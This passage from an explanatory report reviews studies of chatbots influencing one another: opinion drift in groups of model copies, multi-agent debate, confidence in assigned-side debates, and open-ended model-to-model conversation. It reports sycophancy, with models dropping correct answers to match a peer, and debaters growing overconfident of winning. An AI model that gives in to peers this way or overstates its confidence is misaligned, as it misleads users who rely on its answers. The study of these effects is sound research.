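### The same pattern in larger groups

Probine and colleagues had groups of 30 copies of a chatbot post messages about climate change, vaccines and gun control. Each copy saw posts only from the copies it was linked to. The researchers scored each post from −1 to 1 by comparing it with one statement from each side of the issue. They then tested which forces from opinion dynamics predicted the next scores.

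Adding a pull towards one opinion shared by the whole group reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Anchoring each copy to its own starting opinion hardly helped, even though every prompt reminded the copy of that opinion. Giving more weight to like-minded copies hardly helped either. In all nine combinations of model and topic, the shared opinion had more weight than the other copies did.

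The fitted weights make it possible to work out a loop gain for two copies talking alone, which the paper does not report. Three of the nine combinations show the range:

| Model and topic | Weight on own current view | Weight on other copies | Weight on shared opinion | Loop gain for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen3, climate change | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
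| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Even at the highest gain, two copies of Gemma that both started at 0.9 would fall to about 0.48 after ten time steps and settle at 0.41. If they both started at −0.9, they would settle at 0.39.

The Llama pair's behavior could easily be mistaken for escalation. Both copies drift toward a shared opinion, which on gun control is 0.85, so two copies that start at a mild 0.2 end at 0.78. Someone reading the transcript would see both become much more extreme as they talked. But each copy gives the other only 0.4% of the weight, and either would have ended in nearly the same place alone. If the pair started above the shared opinion, at 0.95, a runaway loop would push them higher still, but the fitted equation brings them down to 0.86.

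Both fitted models come close to ruling out amplification in advance. The weights in Probine and colleagues' equation must add up to 1, so the gain can never exceed 1. In Brockers and colleagues' equation, the two copies influence each other in proportion to their difference, so copies that agree cannot push each other further. The small gains are therefore weaker evidence against amplification than they seem. The opinions are better evidence, because pairs that Brockers and colleagues started beyond the trained-in position usually moved back towards it.

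Probine and colleagues warn that the shared opinion may come not only from training but also from the wording of the prompts, the language typical of a topic or the way they scored the posts. Their main models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. They suggest that newer training may teach models to give the current conversation more weight than a fixed stance. This would raise the cross-influence and weaken the anchor, and both changes would increase the gain.

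### Giving in during debates

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Developers use it hoping the models will correct each other's mistakes. Because the questions have known answers, researchers can see when a model drops a correct answer to match another's.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran such debates for five rounds with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. They looked at questions on which two models disagreed at first and one of them was right. On a test of common sense, 80% to 86% of these debates ended without both models giving the right answer. On a harder test of general knowledge, 55% to 63% did. These rates are higher than the 50% expected if one model always gave in and each was equally likely to do so, but debates that ended in disagreement also counted as failures, and questions that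 divide two models are likely to be hard.

Models that more often abandoned correct answers also scored higher for sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is less informative than it seems because GPT-5-mini scored sycophancy by whether models changed their answers to match others without reasoning independently. When the researchers instead set the level of sycophancy through instructions, the effects were modest. Two copies of Qwen got between 82.0% and 83.9% of the common-sense questions right, depending on their instructions, and did worst when both were told to keep the peace.

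Yao and colleagues' results show that models can influence each other strongly, as the equations require. But when one model adopts another's answer, the pair moves no further than a view one of them already held, which is averaging without amplification. The other model also may not cause all of the switching. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) notes that earlier studies of sycophancy in debates had no controls to separate the effect of what the other models said from the effect of the prompt's structure. A model that reads "here are the other answers, now answer again" may switch because the request itself suggests that its first answer was wrong.

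### Debate as a fair game

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) predicts mathematically that debate should make no difference on average. It represents each model's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The model answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

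Suppose two copies each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. There is a 36% chance that both answer correctly, which leaves each urn with five right balls out of seven, or 71%. There is a 48% chance that only one is right, which brings the share of right balls to 57%, and a 16% chance that both are wrong, which brings it to 43%. The average of these shares, weighted by probability, is exactly 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected share stays the same from each round to the next for identical copies that all see each other's answers. This makes the process a martingale, like the gambler's fair game described earlier.

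The copies do count echoes as evidence here, but they do not drift towards certainty on average, as the linked Bayesian bots do. When a copy at 60% adds one ball, a right answer raises its belief by 6.7 points and a wrong one lowers it by 10. Right answers are more frequent by just enough to offset their smaller effect, so the average stays at 60%. In the Bayesian model, a supporting reply raises a belief of 60% by 9.2 points and an opposing one lowers it by 10, so the average rises to 61.5%. Each new answer also matters less to a copy than the last, because the urn holds more balls. This saturation depends on the length of the conversation, not on how extreme the belief is.

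In tests on seven sets of questions, the average accuracy of five debating models stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. A vote among five copies of Qwen 2.5 before any debate gave 77% accuracy, compared with about 71% after five rounds of open debate. Debate probably makes the copies' mistakes more alike, so a vote cancels out fewer of them.

Flat accuracy rules out a general drift towards truth or falsehood, but not escalation. If 60% of debates ended in certainty about the right answer and 40% in certainty about a wrong one, average accuracy would stay at 60% while every model became certain. Batista and Griffiths' users divide in the same way. To detect a spiral, researchers would have to track each model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

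### Rising confidence on opposite sides

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen tracked how confident models were of winning a debate. Ten models debated six policy motions in pairs, each arguing an assigned side over three rounds. After writing each speech, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two models' estimates should add up to about 100%.

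| Setting | Average confidence after first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, each seeing the other's figure | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 62% of the debates between different models, both models finished at least 75% sure of winning. Confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3% within three speeches, which is real escalation. In log-odds, the rise is about 0.6, equivalent to one and a half of the naïve user's validations.

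But the two models became more confident of opposite things, so they were not validating each other. In the feedback models, a listener moves towards the speaker's view, so a confident opponent should have made each debater less sure. Something else must have outweighed this effect, perhaps each model's own speeches, which remained in its context. The third row of the table supports that explanation. Showing the opponent's stated confidence made almost no difference to the result, which suggests that it did not drive the rise.

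In the linear model, this rise corresponds to a self-influence above 1, or to a steady push from the instruction to argue for one side. Testing a chatbot that talks to itself, or gives three speeches with no opponent, would show how much of the rise depends on a second party.

A debater can also expect to win with a case it considers false, and the researchers never asked whether the models believed the motion. Student debaters in an earlier study gave their side a 65% chance of winning on average, which suggests that some of the overconfidence comes from debating itself.

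### Open-ended conversations

All of these studies gave the models a topic, and most gave them a side or an opinion. Delusional spirals usually develop without such instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reports the best-known finding about uninstructed conversations between models. When two copies of the model talked without a task, they nearly always turned to the nature of consciousness, and they often ended by expressing gratitude and using spiritual language.

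No user was there to bring up spiritual themes, so sycophancy towards a person cannot explain the drift towards them. The similar endings of so many conversations suggest a stable fixed point. This could be a trained tendency that each copy would show with any patient listener, or a state that only two copies can sustain together. Replacing one copy with a script of bland, friendly replies would help distinguish these explanations. If the remaining copy still drifted to spiritual themes, the feedback loop would have added little. Under either explanation, a shift in subject and tone does not show growing confidence in a false claim.

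The simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, a conversation between two copies of GPT-4o mini, comes closer to a spiral. However, both copies were playing assigned roles, and the gain could have been above or below 1.

### Terms that change when the user is a model

Mehta and colleagues assume that every influence returns to zero when a new conversation begins. This is a poor assumption for a person but a good one for two chatbots without memory. The feedback loop between the chatbots can run away only within a single conversation, unless the developer gives them a memory or a shared file of notes.

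On the other hand, a conversation between models can be very long, since they can complete fifty exchanges in minutes. The slow loop in the earlier example made almost no difference in five exchanges but a large one by the fiftieth. Brockers and colleagues ran five rounds, as did Yao and colleagues. Prasad and Nguyen ran three, Choi and colleagues no more than five in their main tests, and Geng and colleagues ten. Brockers and colleagues found similar results for Llama when they doubled the number of rounds to ten, but all of these tests were too short to detect a slow loop.

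The term for outside evidence changes as well. Brooks could take his theory to Gemini, and his brother could object to it. Two chatbots receive no outside objections unless a person reads along or they can search for sources, and a sycophantic model may search selectively. For most familiar claims, their training takes the place of an outside critic, but it may not for an invented claim. The fitted studies leave out invented claims, since nearly all their topics are ones on which a model was trained on thousands of opinions.

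An experiment could fill that gap without putting anyone at risk. Researchers could invent a theory that no model has seen, start two copies of a model at several levels of confidence in it, and let them talk for hundreds of exchanges. They would ask each copy for its confidence outside the conversation, as Brockers and colleagues did. In some runs, a neutral script would replace one of the copies. If confidence rose above its starting level only when both copies took part, and rose from high starting points as well as low ones, the pair would have a loop gain above 1.
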